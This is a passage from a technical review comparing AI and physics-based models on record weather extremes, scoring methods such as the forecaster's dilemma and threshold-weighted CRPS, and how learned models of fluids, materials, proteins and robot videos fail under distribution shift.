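where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t and Φ(t) is the share of the curve below t. For t = 1, this is 0.242 / 0.159 = 1.53 standard deviations. For t = 2, it is 0.0540 / 0.0228 = 2.37. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation therefore adds about 0.85 to the shortfall, although the forecast is as good as an average can be.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove the general result without assuming a normal distribution. They conclude that an underestimate that grows with the size of the record does not prove there is a ceiling. They caution that in real data the cases at each margin come from different places and dates, so the observed curve may not follow the theory exactly.

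The same reasoning explains why the AI models forecast too few records. If the old record lies one standard deviation above μ, the outcome exceeds it 16% of the time, but a forecast of μ never does. A single run drawn from the correct distribution would also exceed it 16% of the time.

However, this reply does not explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records. Runs drawn at random from the correct distribution also average μ, whatever the weather turns out to be, so on days that exceed μ + σ they would fall short by the same 1.53 standard deviations on average. Their root-mean-square error would be 1.88 standard deviations, compared with 1.59 for a forecast of μ. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. It may have contained more information about those days, forecast extremes too readily, or been scored against data that suited it better.

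*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence of this. It compares HRES with the average of IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on heat records in 2022. HRES was hotter than the ensemble average in more than 80% of cases. The paper attributes this to HRES being a single run that does not shrink towards the average. But a random run would be hotter than the average only about half the time, so either HRES had extra information or the ensemble was too cool. The paper's other results suggest that the ensemble was too cool, because observed temperatures were above all of its members far more often than below all of them.

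### Scores that count false alarms

Judging forecasts only on events that turned out extreme rewards forecasters who predict an extreme event every day, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

The Brier score shows the problem in its simplest form. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the score is (p − 1)² when the event occurs and p² when it does not, and lower is better. When the true probability is q, the average score is

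q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p = q, so the Brier score is proper. If we score only the days on which the event occurred, the second term disappears and the best choice becomes p = 1, whatever the true probability.

The Brier score ignores how far a record falls. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), on which AIFS-SUBS trains, takes it into account. Its threshold-weighted version counts only the part of the forecast distribution above a chosen value u, such as the old record:

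∫ from u to ∞ of [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, x is the actual outcome, and 1(x ≤ z) equals 1 if x is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. The score stays proper because the threshold comes from past data and not from the outcome.

Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate this with a normally distributed forecast with a mean of 41°C and a standard deviation of 1 K. The old record is 40°C, so the forecast probability of breaking it is 84%. The table shows both scores for three possible outcomes.

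| Actual temperature | Brier score | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 38°C, no record | 0.71 | 0.60 K |
| 41°C, record broken by 1 K | 0.03 | 0.23 K |
| 43°C, record broken by 3 K | 0.03 | 1.45 K |

The Brier score is the same whether the temperature reaches 41°C or 43°C, but the weighted CRPS penalises the forecast for putting so little probability near 43°C. If the temperature does not exceed the 40°C record, both scores penalise the false alarm. The weighted CRPS is then always 0.60 K, because it ignores differences below that threshold.

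Raising the threshold lowers this score or leaves it unchanged, because it shortens the range of the integral. A lower score at a higher threshold therefore does not mean the forecast is better. Researchers instead report the percentage by which one system improves on another at the same threshold.

### AI ensembles on record heat

Both scores need probabilities, which a single forecast does not provide. Several AI models now produce ensembles, and the share of members above the old record serves as the forecast probability. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of its older GenCast, with IFS-ENS. The test covered all land areas in 2022, with forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead and heat records defined relative to 1979 to 2017. They scored the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere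 from which each HRES run starts.

For three-day forecasts of record heat, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than that of IFS-ENS, and GenCast's was 21% better. Forecasting centres usually correct their raw output statistically, so Wessel and colleagues also tested a corrected version of IFS-ENS, which scored 14% better than the raw version. On heat extremes, including records, the AI ensembles were significantly better than the corrected version in 279 of 280 comparisons. In some regions the advantage nearly disappeared, and for records in Australia GenCast improved on IFS-ENS by only 1 or 2%.

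Wessel and colleagues also counted how often a record exceeded every member of an ensemble. This happened for 39 to 45% of records with IFS-ENS and 9 to 17% with WeatherNext 2, depending on the lead time. These percentages deserve less weight than the Brier scores because they cover only records that occurred, so they don't count false alarms. The corrected IFS-ENS had the lowest percentages, at 9 to 16%, partly because it forecast records too often.

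One weakness of this design is that WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021. A temperature that broke the 1979–2017 record may have been less extreme than one from 2018 to 2021, which the training data would have included. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided the problem by defining records from 1979 to 2021. They tested WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a small version of GenCast on a coarser grid of 1.5 degrees, for lead times of two to ten days in 2022. Their main comparison used ERA5 as the truth.

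All four AI ensembles forecast heat and cold records better than IFS-ENS. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted CRPS was better by 18 to 34% for heat and 34 to 41% for cold. Ten days ahead, the gains were 2 to 10% for heat and 9 to 17% for cold. Van Velthoven and colleagues then moved the threshold beyond the old record, in units of the local year-to-year variation in monthly extremes. At two units beyond the record, the two-day advantage for heat was 55 to 62%. If AI forecasts had a hard ceiling at the historical maximum, we would expect their advantage to shrink as the threshold moved further beyond it.

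### Information that a raw forecast hides

The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested do not produce ensembles, but Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) found a way to score them as probabilistic forecasts in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. For each model and place, they replaced every forecast with a probability distribution based on the outcomes that followed similar forecasts. The method assumes only that a higher forecast should never lead to a distribution shifted toward lower values. If a model consistently forecasts 38°C before days that reach 41°C, the replacement corrects this bias, and the score measures how well the forecasts separate hot days from ordinary ones.

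On this measure, GraphCast did better than HRES on 2020 records for every variable, type of record and lead time. The variables included rainfall, which Zhang and colleagues had left out because ERA5's rainfall data have substantial regional biases.

But Biegert and colleagues fitted the replacement distributions to the same 2020 data that they used for scoring, so the fit included the record values. A model whose raw forecasts never exceeded the old record could therefore still receive a distribution that did. The result shows that the AI forecasts contained useful information about records, but not that a forecaster in 2020 could have used all of it. When they instead fitted the distributions to 2018 and 2019 data and applied them to 2020, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES largely held at the 1st and 99th percentiles. The gap between potential and achieved accuracy generally widened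 at more extreme thresholds.

Biegert and colleagues also report a parallel test on 2022, in which they started HRES and three AI models from the same analysis and scored them against it. Even in this setup, HRES did best at short lead times, but it no longer consistently did best at longer ones. The AI models mostly erred by missing records, and HRES by raising false alarms. Most of the change in the rankings came from miscalibration (forecasts that were systematically too weak or too strong) rather than from failing to tell which days would be extreme.

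A statistical correction can in principle fix forecasts that are consistently too weak, but it needs past cases of similar severity, and there are none for events beyond the record.

### Where the heat gains come from

Some of the evidence from AI ensembles supports the critics. Van Velthoven and colleagues split each improvement into the part from cases where a record was broken and the part from cases where none was. For heat records two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases where no record was broken. For the other three models, the share was 54 to 58%. Much of the advantage therefore comes from fewer false alarms. Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events, but it is weaker evidence that a model can forecast an unprecedented heatwave when one is coming.

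The contrast is sharpest at the highest threshold, two units beyond the record, where only 28 heat cases occurred in 2022 out of about 4.8 million, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. IFS-ENS forecast such cases about eight times as often as they occurred, equivalent to more than 200 cases, so any system that gave them less probability would have gained on it. WeatherNext 2 beat IFS-ENS by 61% on the proper score, but on the 28 cases themselves its full distribution was 18% worse. Judging by those 28 cases alone would bring back the forecaster's dilemma, but they are also the only direct evidence about extreme heat that occurred. A city that would lose far more from a missed heatwave than from a false alarm might reasonably care about them most.

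The cold records support the AI models more directly. There were 203 cold cases at the same depth, and all four AI ensembles scored better than IFS-ENS on the cases that occurred. WeatherNext 2 averaged 0.38 K on these cases, compared with 0.74 K for IFS-ENS.

AI models are weakest on wind. ArchesWeatherGen beat IFS-ENS on wind records at every lead time and every margin beyond the old record tested. U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 beat IFS-ENS at the old record but were about 5% worse ten days ahead at two units beyond the record. The small GenCast was worse than IFS-ENS throughout, by 29% at the old record two days ahead. It was designed to use little compute, so its results are weak evidence about the full GenCast, but the evidence doesn't support a general claim that AI ensembles are better at forecasting record winds.

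### Which dataset counts as the truth

All of these comparisons need a reference dataset of past weather, and the two usual choices often disagree about records. Using the same thresholds for both, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis. Only 317,268 appeared in both. The two differ strongly over mountains, where the finer grid of the operational analysis resolves valleys and peaks that ERA5 smooths out.

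In their main test, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice: they scored the AI models against ERA5 and scored HRES against its own analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on the 1.5-degree grid and scored every model against both datasets. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of two-day forecasts for events that are records in ERA5.

| Event | Model | Scored against ERA5 | Scored against operational analysis |
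|---|---|---|---|
| Heat records | HRES | 2.27 K | 0.87 K |
| Heat records | GraphCast | 1.42 K | 1.40 K |
| Wind records | HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Wind records | GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For heat, each model is more accurate than the other when its own starting data serve as the truth. The forecasts and the selected events are the same in both columns, so only the choice of dataset can explain the reversal. The reversal also occurs over all temperature cases, so it is not specific to extremes. Part of HRES's apparent failure against ERA5, and of GraphCast's against the operational analysis, is probably a systematic difference between the two datasets.

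The wind result is more robust, because HRES has the smaller error on observed records against both ERA5 and the operational analysis. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues selected cases in which both models forecast a wind record, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5, and the two models' errors were nearly equal against the operational analysis.

The result of their version of Zhang and colleagues' check against selection effects also depends on the dataset. When GraphCast and HRES both forecast a heat record, HRES was more accurate against the operational analysis, as Zhang and colleagues had found, but GraphCast was more accurate against ERA5.

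The AI ensembles have the same problem. Against the operational analysis, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and the small GenCast were generally worse than IFS-ENS at the threshold of the old heat record, though for most lead times they were better at thresholds further beyond the record. WeatherNext 2, which its developers had fine-tuned on the operational analysis, instead lost its consistent lead over IFS-ENS on record heat when Wessel and colleagues scored it against ERA5. In that comparison, IFS-ENS had the better Brier score for forecasts valid at midnight UTC.

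Van Velthoven and colleagues suggest that IFS-ENS may also be at a disadvantage because the record thresholds come from ERA5, whose climate differs from that of the ensemble's model. Where the model runs hotter than ERA5, it would forecast too many records even if its weather forecast were otherwise perfect. This could explain some of the AI ensembles' growing advantage at greater depths.

Weather stations offer an imperfect alternative, since both datasets already use their readings. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts with readings from 5,778 stations and defined records from each station's history. WeatherNext 2 improved on the Brier score of IFS-ENS by 10% three days ahead and by 19% at three and a half days, and GenCast by 7% and 16%. Half of the station records still exceeded every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for IFS-ENS. The AI ensembles therefore also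 outperform IFS-ENS on heat when judged against station data, but by a smaller margin than when judged against the operational analysis.

### Cyclones with the newer models

The deletion experiment used a model that issues a single forecast, so it did not test how well AI ensembles forecast strong cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* covers 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength from 2021 to 2023 and 2025. It measures how much probability an ensemble gave to each storm's actual path. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 did better than IFS-ENS on about 90% of the 41 storms that met the study's scoring conditions, and the operational GenCast did better on 78%. From 2021 to 2023, a GenCast trained only on ERA5 did better than IFS-ENS on 68% of 106 storms.

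The AI ensembles were less successful at forecasting storm strength. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both gave peak winds that were too weak for much of the 15-day forecast, while the average bias of IFS-ENS stayed within 10%. This error may come from the training data rather than a failure to extrapolate, because ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. Both models were trained on ERA5 and then fine-tuned on the operational analysis, and the intensities they forecast stayed closer to ERA5.

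In the study, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast produced storms that were too weak but had roughly the right relation between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis.

These results bear only indirectly on the deletion experiment, because the sample starts at category 1 and the models had trained on many storms as strong as most of those in the test. The study also includes only cyclones that formed, so it cannot measure how often the ensembles forecast storms that never appeared. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* cites TCBench, a benchmark in which the US weather service's physics-based ensemble predicted cyclone tracks more accurately than the AI ensembles tested.

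### Local records and global records

London had never recorded 40°C before July 2022, but ERA5 contains many such days in hotter places. Zhang and colleagues treat any value beyond the range for its grid cell and month as out-of-distribution. For a model trained on global data, many of these events are probably more like the Dubai storm than like a category 5 cyclone when strong cyclones are missing from the training data. A model can therefore score well on local records through translocation alone, by applying what it learned from similar events in other regions.

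Two groups using different grids, record periods and mixes of models have shown that AI ensembles can beat the leading physics-based ensemble at forecasting record local heat over land. That is enough to reject the claim that AI forecasts generally fail when a local record is broken. However, both groups tested on 2022, and the size and location of the advantage could differ in a year with other heatwaves. The evidence on wind is mixed, and neither group tested rainfall.

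It is not yet known whether these ensembles can forecast an event with no precedent anywhere. Zhang and colleagues expect them to struggle as single-forecast models do, because they train on the same ERA5 data. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out such limits. They suggest more deletion experiments and tests on large sets of simulated weather that include extremes absent from the observed record. Running the deletion experiment on an ensemble model would separate two possible causes of FourCastNet's failure, which are that it forecasts a single value and that its training data lacked category 5 storms. If the retrained ensemble gave those storms a realistic probability, much of the failure would come from forecasting a single value. If it gave them almost none, the cause would be the missing storms.

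## Does the same problem appear in models of fluids, materials and moving objects?

Learned models of fluids, molecules and moving objects fail under distribution shift in much the same way as weather and climate models. They usually work on new cases close to their training data and often fail on cases further away, and ordinary test scores only partly predict these failures. The size of the failures and the quality of the evidence vary widely between fields. The evidence varies because researchers can compute the right answer for a small equation in a fraction of a second, while the right answer for an altered protein may be unknown.

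### Equations for fluids, waves and reactions

Several groups now build physics foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on simulations of many different equations so that users can adapt them to new problems instead of starting over. Chu and colleagues tested five designs (DPOT, GPhyT, MORPH, MPP and Poseidon) on their grid of 25 combinations of time step and starting pattern. They trained one version of each design from scratch and adapted three pretrained sizes of each. With eight equations, three mixtures of training data and five prediction horizons, this gives 5 × 4 × 8 × 3 × 25 × 5 = 60,000 measurements, each an average over 50 test simulations. The measurements are far from independent, because the same trained networks produced the results for all 25 conditions and all five horizons.

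The error measure divides the size of the error by the size of the true field, so a forecast of zero everywhere scores 1. Even in the training conditions, errors varied widely between equations. The median error was 0.011 for the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a spreading population. One pretrained version of MORPH scored 1.33 on the wave equation, worse than forecasting zero.

Changing the time step increased the error most. The networks trained on simulations that kept every second, third or fourth frame, and the tests outside this range kept every frame or every fifth one. The median error under this shift was 1.9 times the error in the training conditions, compared with 1.3 times for starting patterns outside the training range. On the wave equation, the error rose about ninefold for both the longer and the shorter step. Harder data cannot explain the increase for the shorter step,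 because less happens between frames and the forecast should be easier. Missing information cannot easily explain it either, because the networks receive five frames as input, which show how fast the system is changing.

Pretraining did not reliably help. In 15 of the 40 combinations of design and equation, a pretrained network had larger errors across the 25 conditions than a network of the same size trained from scratch. Pretraining reduced Poseidon's errors by 38% on a decaying turbulent flow but roughly tripled them on the Fisher–KPP equation. The largest of the three pretrained sizes was the best in 23 of the 40 combinations, but the smallest beat a larger one in a quarter of the comparisons.

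The designs also failed in different ways. DPOT's errors varied least across equations in the training conditions but increased the most under shift, by a factor of 8.7 on average. MORPH's errors grew fastest over time, and in the five frames beyond the trained horizon they were 22.8 times its first-frame error. Across all the networks, first-frame error correlated strongly with average error over ten frames (a rank correlation of 0.86) but almost not at all with how fast errors grew (0.04).

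Chu and colleagues conclude that more complex training data does not close the gap under shift, and by their ratios the gap even seems to widen. The apparent widening depends on how they average. When they gave more weight to complex cases in training, the average error under a shifted time step fell from 0.436 to 0.424, and the average error in the training conditions fell from 0.240 to 0.224. The average ratio between the two nevertheless rose from 4.33 to 4.98, whereas dividing the average errors gives only 1.8 and 1.9. The average ratio is much larger because equations with tiny training errors dominate it, since an increase from 0.01 to 0.09 counts as ninefold. Someone forecasting at an unfamiliar time step would still do slightly better with the more complex data.

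### Is the conventional solver really slower?

A conventional solver applies the same equations whether or not anyone has simulated similar conditions before. Speed is therefore the main reason to accept a learned solver's weakness under shift, and for years many papers overstated how much faster learned solvers were.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) sets out two rules for comparing learned solvers fairly with conventional ones. The first is to compare them at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a conventional solver also becomes much faster on a coarser grid. The second is to use a conventional solver that is efficient for the problem. McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers that compared the speed of the two kinds of solver on equations related to fluids. Of these, 76 reported that the learned solver was faster,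 but 60 of the 76 broke at least one rule. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional solvers. In nine, the stronger solver was at least 100 times faster than the original baseline, and in seven it beat the learned solver. They chose mainly highly cited papers on simple problems, so the seven-in-ten result may not hold for complicated shapes or three-dimensional flows.

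Some newer work follows the first rule explicitly. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) lowers the resolution of the numerical solver until its accuracy matches that of the network. The paper's new network is still faster than the numerical solver, but by less than the orders of magnitude reported in some earlier papers. Many existing neural solvers are slower than the numerical one.

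Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, compared neural networks with a suitable conventional solver on each of three problems: flow through porous rock, a two-dimensional turbulent flow, and air pressure on the surface of a vehicle. On all three, the networks were faster at low to moderate accuracy but slower at high accuracy. Their error fell slowly with more training data. For the porous rock, eight times as much data reduced the error from 0.92% to 0.49%, and at that rate halving the error takes about ten times as much data. Huang and Stuart left the computation needed for training out of the comparison, which favours the networks, and they say this is reasonable only if the trained model generalises well.

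Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, count the training cost. Let B be the time spent on generating data and training, C_n the time the network takes for one solution, and C_s the time a conventional solver takes at the same accuracy. The network pays for itself after

N* = B / (C_s − C_n)

solutions, and never does if C_n is at least as large as C_s. One of their two-dimensional flow simulations takes 0.0435 seconds on a graphics processor. A network that cost 1,000 seconds to produce could not break even on that problem before 23,000 solutions, even if its own forecasts took no time at all. On simple problems like this one, the networks typically needed hundreds of thousands of solutions to break even. On flows past several obstacles, which cost about a thousand times as much to simulate, they needed a few thousand.

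These figures are for solutions that resemble the training data, because the study included no shifted conditions. If engineers have to retrain the network for each new range of speeds or shapes, they incur much of B again. A network that needs 5,000 solutions to break even would then need about that many in every new range.

### New temperatures and new elements

Materials scientists use machine-learned interatomic potentials as emulators to predict the energy of atoms and the forces on them. The training data usually come from density functional theory (DFT), a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. Researchers often train a potential at room temperature and then test it on hotter atoms, which move farther from their resting positions.

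*Orchestr.AI* (2026) applies this test to 3BPA, a flexible drug-like molecule. The table gives the typical energy error (root-mean-square, in thousandths of an electronvolt) of five potentials trained only on structures at 300 K.

| Potential | Tested at 300 K | Tested at 600 K | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SchNet | 17.2 | 55.3 | 3.2 |
| PaiNN | 9.5 | 34.7 | 3.7 |
| MACE | 5.4 | 13.5 | 2.5 |
| Allegro | 4.5 | 13.0 | 2.9 |
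| NequIP | 3.5 | 12.4 | 3.5 |

Every error grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3.7, but the ranking of the five potentials did not change. An ordinary test would have picked the best one, though it would also have exaggerated the differences among the top three. NequIP's error is 35% below MACE's at 300 K and only 9% below at 600 K. The errors probably grew partly because hot molecules cover a wider range of energies, which makes them harder to predict.

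Tests on unseen elements are less consistent. Li and colleagues showed that most of their 700 "unseen" groups of materials lay well inside the region that the training data covered. Removing every crystal with a particular symmetry from the training data barely hurt their best network, ALIGNN, which kept an R² above 0.95 in every such test, because a slight stretch changes a crystal's symmetry classification while barely moving its atoms. The ranking of the models in these tests closely followed their ordinary scores.

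The ranking of the models changed for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, whose chemistry differs most from that of the remaining elements. A random forest, a much simpler method that averages many decision trees, had the largest error of the five models on ordinary test data from the same database (0.090 electronvolts per atom, against 0.033 for ALIGNN), but it came first or second on these three elements. A language model that reads text descriptions of crystals did well on ordinary data but did worst in most of the tests with a missing element. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model treats each element's symbol as an unrelated word. The other models describe an element by properties such as its place in the periodic table, so they represent a missing element as similar to its neighbours.

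Even the worst of these predictions could still help a chemist who only wants to rank candidate materials. ALIGNN's predicted energies for hydrogen compounds were systematically too high, but their correlation with the true values was 0.7. For oxygen compounds, the correlation was 0.9.

A test on gold alloys shows the same kind of error. *Learning Between the Lines* (2026) starts from a potential for alloys of 12 metals, adds 1,170 structures of pure gold to its training data, and tests it on 1,992 structures that combine gold with one of the other metals. For low-energy structures, the predicted energies closely followed the DFT values (R² = 0.993) but were too high by 0.16 electronvolts per atom on average. If that offset is about the same for all gold alloys, it cancels when researchers compare two alloys with equal amounts of gold. It does not cancel when they calculate whether an alloy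 is more stable than the separate metals, because the potential learned the energy of pure gold directly.

### Familiar parts in new molecules

*Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues, 2026) presents five tests in which the training molecules contain every part of the test molecules. The researchers compared each potential's errors on the new molecules with its errors on new arrangements of the training molecules. In most of the tests, MACE had the smallest force errors among the models trained from scratch.

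| Training molecules | Test molecules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain carbon chains with 2–6 carbons | Chains with 7–13 carbons | Many models predict forces well |
| Mainly alcohols and aldehydes | Carboxylic acids, which combine the two groups | MACE's force errors over 10 times larger, energy errors over 100 times |
| Acids with one carboxyl group | Acids with two | MACE's force errors almost 10 times larger, energy errors about 1,000 times |
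| Chains with two acid groups or two amine groups | Amino acids, with one of each | A smaller gap |
| Carboxylic acids | Alcohols and aldehydes | Force errors typically about 10 times larger |

Longer chains were the only change that most of the models handled with little trouble. When the models failed on carboxylic acids, their errors were concentrated on the carboxyl group, and their predictions for the rest of the chain were accurate. The predicted forces mostly pointed in the right direction but had the wrong strength.

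Atom counts may explain part of the thousandfold energy error in the third test. Every training acid with n carbon atoms has 2n hydrogens and two oxygens, so the training energies determine the combined contribution of one carbon and two hydrogens, but not that of hydrogen alone. A test acid with two carboxyl groups has 2n − 2 hydrogens, so its total energy depends on hydrogen's separate contribution. This is underspecification, caused by two inputs that always vary together. Forces depend only on how the energy changes as atoms move, so a constant error in the energy does not affect them, and the force errors grew far less.

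Nourollah and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the underlying physics would pass these tests. For the last test, they concede that the bonds in an alcohol differ physically from those inside a carboxyl group, so some of the chemistry is new.

Pretraining on a wide range of materials and molecules did not solve the problem. Before fine-tuning, a version of MACE pretrained on a large materials collection had similar errors on a training molecule and a test molecule, probably because its pretraining data covered molecules similar to both. Fine-tuning on the training molecules greatly reduced the errors on those molecules but barely changed the errors on new ones. One of the three databases that Li and colleagues used holds about 146,000 materials, while each of these tests has at most a few dozen training molecules. Wide coverage probably explains much of the difference between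 the mostly good results on unseen elements and the poor results here.

Another approach is to build more physics into the model. *Generalizing Abell–Tersoff bond-order potential* (Kohata, 2026) adds flexible terms to an older formula for the strength of chemical bonds. On silicon, carbon, water and small molecules, the resulting potential is about as accurate as existing ones within the training range and more accurate at unseen high pressures and temperatures.

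### Proteins with the binding site removed

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Cofolding models such as AlphaFold3 predict the shape of the protein and the position of the drug, or ligand, together. In one standard test where the pocket is known, AlphaFold3 places the ligand correctly in over 93% of cases, compared with about 60% for a physics-based docking program.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether such predictions change when the features that cause binding are removed. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds the small molecule ATP, and made three versions in which they replaced every amino acid that touches the ATP. The first version used glycine, which has almost no side chain and leaves an empty hole. The second used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the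 pocket. In the third, they replaced each amino acid with one that has dissimilar properties. They then ran AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on the altered proteins.

With glycine, all four models kept the ATP in nearly the same position, although the positive charges that had held it were gone. With phenylalanine, two models left the ATP entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so memorization could explain these results. But three of the four models behaved the same way on a second protein, MEK1, with a ligand complex that was not in the training data.

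Masters and colleagues then applied the three changes to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold3 on them. Among high-confidence predictions, 78% had the ligand in the right place before the changes, and between 42% and 52% still had it there afterwards.

No experiment has measured where the ligand would go in these altered proteins. The phenylalanine test is the most convincing because it leaves no room for the ligand. The glycine test is weaker because a ligand might still sit loosely in the emptied pocket. Cofolding models are also trained on structures in which a ligand did bind, so their training data contain few examples of ligands that do not.

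Predictions for real mutations can be checked against measured structures. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.55 between the measured and predicted size of the structural change at the mutated site. AlphaFold3 predicted poorly for the mutations that disturb the protein most, where copying the familiar structure gives the largest errors. Boltz-2 gave similar results.

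Studies of unfamiliar ligands differ on how serious the problem is. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* tested four models on 2,600 systems and found that accuracy fell as the systems became less similar to the training data. But *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* found that models performed well on ligands unlike those in training. AlphaFold3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 placed the centre of the ligand within 2.5 ångströms of its true position in 90 to 92% of 489 structures, compared with 80% for a conventional docking program. All of these structures involve a single enzyme, Mac1, so the ligand varies but the pocket stays the same. The two results are compatible if a model mainly needs a familiar pocket to place a new ligand approximately.

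*Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* tested co-folding models on complexes of proteins and peptides (short chains of amino acids) chosen to avoid overlap with the training data. All the models did substantially worse on these complexes than on an older benchmark. The physics-based docking program HADDOCK outperformed them all, producing a high-quality first prediction for 73.7% of the complexes. However, HADDOCK had an advantage because it did not have to predict how the protein changes shape when the peptide binds.

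### Videos of pushing, pouring and stacking

Robotics researchers train video models to predict what a camera would record, given a picture of a scene and a sequence of robot actions. A robot could use such a model to try out actions before performing them. In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model with about 200 million parameters on eight simulated tasks. They trained a separate copy for each task, usually on just under 2,000 recordings, and then changed one feature of the scene.

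Most pixels in these videos never change, so an ordinary average of the error over all pixels mainly measures how well the model copies the background. Xue and colleagues therefore also report an error that weights each pixel by how much it changes in the true video. The table gives this error in thousandths.

| Task | What changes in the shifted test | Familiar scenes | Shifted scenes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
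| Push cubes | Number or position of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Stack cubes | Direction of the target | 10.9 | 13.4 | 1.2 |
| Push a rope | Longer rope | 2.6 | 12.9 | 4.9 |
| Push a cloth over a ball | Size and starting position of the cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 | 1.5 |
| Push sand | Amount or arrangement of sand | 6.2 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| Pour water | Amount of water | 11.8 | 14.2 | 1.2 |
| Move a seven-joint arm | Wider range of targets | 13.5 | 53.8 | 4.0 |
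| Move a two-joint arm | Targets in unseen corners | 5.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that models generalise well on simple geometric tasks but poorly on deforming materials and on control with many joints. They single out the seven-joint arm and the cloth, which have the largest absolute increases in error, but the rope has the largest relative increase. The training ropes were 2.0 to 2.8 metres long. On a 3.1-metre rope, only 11% longer than the longest of these, the error rose almost fivefold. It was still far below the model's error on familiar cloth, because the model had been so accurate on familiar ropes.

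A shifted test can also be easier than the ordinary one. In the cube result, error fell by a third, most likely because the shifted scenes contained simpler motion. In another version of the cloth task, in which two grippers move independently, the ordinary pixel error was 12.9 on familiar scenes and 6.9 on shifted ones. Without a model trained on the shifted scenes for comparison, the effect of the shift cannot be separated from the difficulty of the scenes. The sand result is also unclear because the paper describes the shift both as twice as many particles and as new random arrangements, which would be a much smaller change.

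The videos show errors that a pixel score understates. When the amount of water or sand was unfamiliar, some of it sometimes vanished during the prediction, and cubes occasionally disappeared. A simulation of solid objects keeps every cube, whatever the starting scene.

Increasing model size helped more consistently here than in the tests by Chu and colleagues. Going from about 200 million to 800 million parameters reduced the arm's ordinary pixel error by 19% on familiar scenes and by 32% on shifted ones. For the cloth, the reductions were 7% and 16%. The largest model's error on the arm was still 3.8 times as high under shift as on familiar scenes, compared with 4.5 times for the smallest. Xue and colleagues ran this comparison on only two of the eight tasks. All eight are simulations, so the results do not show how well the model would perform with real cameras and materials.

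### What the right answer costs

The best-controlled tests come from fields where researchers can compute the right answer quickly. For each equation, Chu and colleagues needed 250 test simulations to cover all 25 conditions. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues report a speed of 0.0435 seconds per simulation for their simplest flow, at which 250 simulations would take about 11 seconds. Flows past obstacles take about a thousand times as long, so 250 of those would take about three hours. Robot simulators are also fast enough that Xue and colleagues could give each task its own shifted test set.

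Nourollah and colleagues could include only a limited number of molecules in their tests because each one needs a long simulation with DFT calculations. For proteins, the right answer usually comes from an experiment. Researchers can test a model on the 489 measured structures of Mac1, but they have only chemical reasoning to judge its predictions for a protein that nobody has made.

The tests that need the least computation therefore cover the problems where a learned model saves the least. An equation that takes a twentieth of a second to solve hardly needs an emulator, and the learned solvers that Zhang, Marwah and colleagues tested became worthwhile soonest on the flows that took the most computation to simulate. Thorough shifted tests also take the most computation for those flows. Climate models are an extreme case. A physics-based model can supply reference data for a warmer world,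 but each run is slow, and one run per scenario is not enough because of internal variability.

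## What do large simulation ensembles cost, and how many runs does a fair test need?

Climate scientists want emulators because large ensembles of physics-based simulations take a lot of computing. But testing an emulator in a climate outside its training data can require the same kind of ensemble they hoped to avoid. Whether the emulator still saves computing depends on how much each run uses and how many runs the test needs.

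### The cost of a physics-based ensemble

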